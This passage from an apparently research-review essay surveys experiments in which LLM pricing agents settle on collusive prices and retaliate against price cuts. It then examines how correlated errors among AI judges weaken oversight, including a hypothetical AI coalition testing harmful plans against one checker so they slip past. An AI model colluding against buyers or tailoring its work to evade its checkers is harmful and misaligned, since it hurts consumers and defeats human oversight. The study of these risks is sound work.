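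The experimenters tried two sets of instructions, 21 times each. The first told the agents not to do anything that undermined profitability, and the second pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually brings in more sales. Neither mentioned collusion, but both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were much higher under the first set, and some were above the monopoly price. The experimenters also rewound finished runs and wrote a worry about price wars into an agent's notes. The agent then charged more, which suggests that such worries help keep prices up.

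Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first instructions, 76 percent of runs ended with prices above the competitive level, but only about 5 percent above the monopoly level. With the second instructions, which differed by one sentence, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

The number of sellers matters too. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, to set sellers' prices. Two sellers told to care only about the present charged about the competitive price. When sellers were told to care about long-run profit, their markup over the competitive price was 22 percent with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. The theory of the critical discount factor would predict the lower markups with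 four and five sellers, but not the rise with three. A new entrant of the same kind as the incumbents may therefore join their collusion instead of disrupting it.

What AI sellers can see also affects the prices they set. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two firms with identical products, where the cheaper firm gets every customer, so competition should push the price down almost to cost. AI sellers that saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's, still kept prices high. Those that received only summaries of past results, and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, ended up near the competitive price. In further tests, hiding the rival's price and summarising the record lowered prices the most. This fits Ivaldi and colleagues' warning about sellers who can see one another's prices.

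### Would anyone retaliate?

These results look like tacit collusion, but a high price alone doesn't show that sellers would retaliate against a price cut. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for retaliation directly. They copied a market partway through a run, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the other seller's behaviour in the copy and in the original.

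Of nine AI pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 retaliated against a price cut. It matched a 10 percent cut in full, while a seller interested only in the current round's profit would have followed a little over a third of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many of the other agents seem to have used rules of thumb. When Tran and Yu changed the currency so that every amount was ten times larger, six of the seven agents they checked moved their prices relative to the competitive level, although the new currency gave them no economic reason to.

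They also trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two rivals, one that copied the model's last price and one that kept undercutting it. When the trained model later faced a copy of itself, both versions typically charged about twice their costs, so they could not be told apart by their prices, but they responded differently to the forced price cut. The version trained against the copycat ignored the cut, which made cutting profitable. The version trained against the undercutter matched it, and most of the reduction remained eight rounds later. In four of nine training runs, this made the cut unprofitable.

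The difference matters for a rival whose job is to bring prices down. A seller that wants profit has good reason not to undercut the pair that retaliates, but a seller told to serve buyers has no such reason, and its price cut would lead that pair to cut prices too. If it faced the pair that ignores cuts, its low price would help only the buyers who switched, much as Chile's public pharmacies mainly helped their own customers.

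### Adding a different kind of seller

Keppo and colleagues paired a patient DeepSeek-R1 seller with several rivals. One was a Q-learning program, which is far simpler than a language model. It tries out prices and tracks how profitable each has been.

| Rival of the patient AI seller | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| An identical seller | 22% |
| A smaller model, also patient | 21% |
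| A seller told to care only about the present | 10% |
| A Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A seller with less market data | 7% |
| A Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |

A difference in ability barely helped buyers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Differences in aims, information and method helped much more. The Q-learning program probably helped most because it could not recognise the other seller's high prices as an invitation to collude.

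A model from another developer is an obvious candidate for an independent rival. For *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-seller markets in September 2026, using the cheapest current models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each combination ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The table gives the sellers' average profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 100 is what a monopolist would earn.

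| Sellers in the market | Profit | Average of the same models in separate markets |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79 | |
| Four Gemini | 72 | |
| Four DeepSeek | 24 | |
| Four GPT | −15 | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 | 76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73 | 48 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33 | 52 |
| One of each | 2 | 40 |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because they charged too much, often more than a monopolist would, and lost customers, so buyers did not benefit.

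DeepSeek's model was the most competitive of the four when it faced only copies of itself, but Gemini led it to charge well above the competitive price of 1.33. Gemini opened at a high price and came down only part of the way. The DeepSeek sellers settled at 1.79, just below Gemini's 1.85, and earned more than Gemini did, like the small firms in Bos and Harrington's model that price just below a cartel. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about a fifth of the time, so prices stayed high.

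The market with one model from each developer came close to competition, though three of its 20 runs still ended near the monopoly profit. Of Lee's seven mixtures, only this one had an effect that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of mixtures tested, and only on one of two tests. Lee also describes an earlier experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Using models from different developers is therefore weak protection against collusion by itself.

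Simple rules have produced both the best and the worst results. One rule that Bichler and colleagues tested raises the price by one step after a sale and lowers it by one step after a round without any. From the third round, the AI seller matched the rule's price, and the two split the customers. This counted as a sale under the rule, so its price rose, and the AI seller followed. By round 21 both were charging the highest price the market allowed. This was a single run, but it shows how easily a clever seller can lead a predictable one to higher prices.

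Another program could see the AI seller's price and calculate what it would have earned at each price it could charge. It kept its price one or two steps below the AI seller's and took 71 percent of the joint profit over 300 rounds. Buyers saved very little for about the first 200 rounds. Then the AI seller stopped charging its high price, and both prices fell a long way.

Garra added a third seller that chose its prices at random, centred on 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With the same instructions that had led to high prices, the two DeepSeek sellers' average price fell from 1.73 to about 1.33. An extra seller lowers the competitive price anyway, here to about 1.38, but the average ended below that in all 14 runs. Neither DeepSeek seller could reach an understanding with the third because it ignored their prices.

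This is the best experimental support for an independent rival, but it is limited. The experiment had only seven runs for each set of instructions, all with one model. The newcomer was present in every round, so it never had to bring down an established high price. Prices were also below the competitive level, which suggests that the two sellers were missing chances to earn more, so a more capable model might have raised prices again.

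### The test nobody seems to have run

None of these experiments included an AI seller told to serve buyers, and there seems to be no published test of one. It would be fairly easy to run. The experimenters would start with two or three capable AI sellers that had settled on a high price, and use a forced price cut to check whether they retaliate. They would then add one of four newcomers halfway through:

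- another copy of the same model, told to maximise profit
- another developer's model, also told to maximise profit
- a fixed rule that sells slightly above cost
- a model told to keep buyers' bills low while covering its own costs

Comparing the last two newcomers would show whether judgement helps or only gives the incumbents a way to influence the newcomer. Each newcomer should run once with enough capacity for the whole market and once with enough for a tenth of it, because a small outsider may barely affect the incumbents' price. The incumbents should also be able to send it messages and offer it a share of their profits, so that the test includes the bargain that Yudkowsky expects. Finally, the experimenters should remove the newcomer and measure how quickly the high price returns.

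The main result would be the incumbents' prices compared with the competitive price for the new number of sellers. If the newcomer's price rose gradually over a thousand rounds, it would have been drawn into the collusion despite its instructions.

### From simulated shops to lasting aims

Even from that test, we would learn little about capable agents that have aims of their own. In these markets, the experimenters give each agent an aim that lasts only until the run ends. Lee's sellers could see only the last 20 rounds and two short notes to themselves. An agent with a lasting aim might accept a poor result in one market to get a better one elsewhere, or care more about gaining authority than about profit, and price records would not measure either motive.

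The agents also had only one thing to decide, and couldn't buy a rival, cut off its computing power, or promise it a share of future gains. Tran and Yu warn that negotiation or longer memories might allow collusion they didn't see, and that a seller that punishes only large or repeated price cuts could pass part of their test. They say their results don't show that deployed systems are safe.

Most of the experiments used small or cheap models, and it is unclear whether more capable ones would charge higher or lower prices. Some of the high prices came from confusion, as when the GPT sellers drifted above the monopoly price, and more capable models should make fewer such mistakes. But they might also be better at retaliation, which takes some skill.

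### Do different models make different mistakes?

A rival that checks the coalition's work, rather than competing with it, has to notice the mistakes the coalition's agents make. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. They used results from 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent at random.

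Models from the same company were more alike, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They also found that models judge similar models leniently. Alibaba's large Qwen2.5 model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a much larger Llama model 67 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41. A checker that resembled the coalition's agents might therefore approve too much of their work without intending to help them.

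Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right more than 90 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models.

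Larger panels of AI models help less than their size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one shared failure would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these may not be real errors, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people chose, and people often disagreed. On forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three developers, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Surprising events push forecasters' errors in the same direction, but this affects people as well as models.

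### Two checkers that fail together

Suppose an AI coalition submits 1,000 harmful plans, and a checker misses 10 percent of them, or 100. If a second checker is just as good and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it also misses 10 percent of those 100, so only 10 plans get past both.

Now suppose the second checker misses 60 of the 100 harmful plans that the first one missed. It is still right 90 percent of the time overall, but six times as many harmful plans get past both checkers. The correlation between the two checkers' errors is then 0.56, the same as Hossain and colleagues measured for the three leading models.

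They use a standard formula to convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Kohli's nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, were equivalent to about 2.2. The formula describes how much information the average vote contains, not how often the majority is right, but it shows why adding similarly correlated judges soon stops helping.

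The example also assumes that the coalition doesn't tailor its plans to the checkers. If its agents could test plans on the first checker and submit only those it misses, the independent second checker would still catch 90 percent of them, while the correlated one would catch 40 percent.

These studies measure whether models make the same unintended mistakes, not whether they would collude. Two models with very different blind spots could still both accept a coalition's offer, and two that make the same mistakes might not cooperate with each other. A standing check needs both kinds of independence, and so far researchers have good measurements only of the first.

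Weaker models may be more useful here than their scores suggest. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation, about 0.07, between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On the 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok on their own. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3 percent and those three scored 68.0. That gap is only ten pairs and could be chance, but it suggests that a public model such as Apertus, which is too weak to compete with the leading models on price, might still catch some of the mistakes they share.
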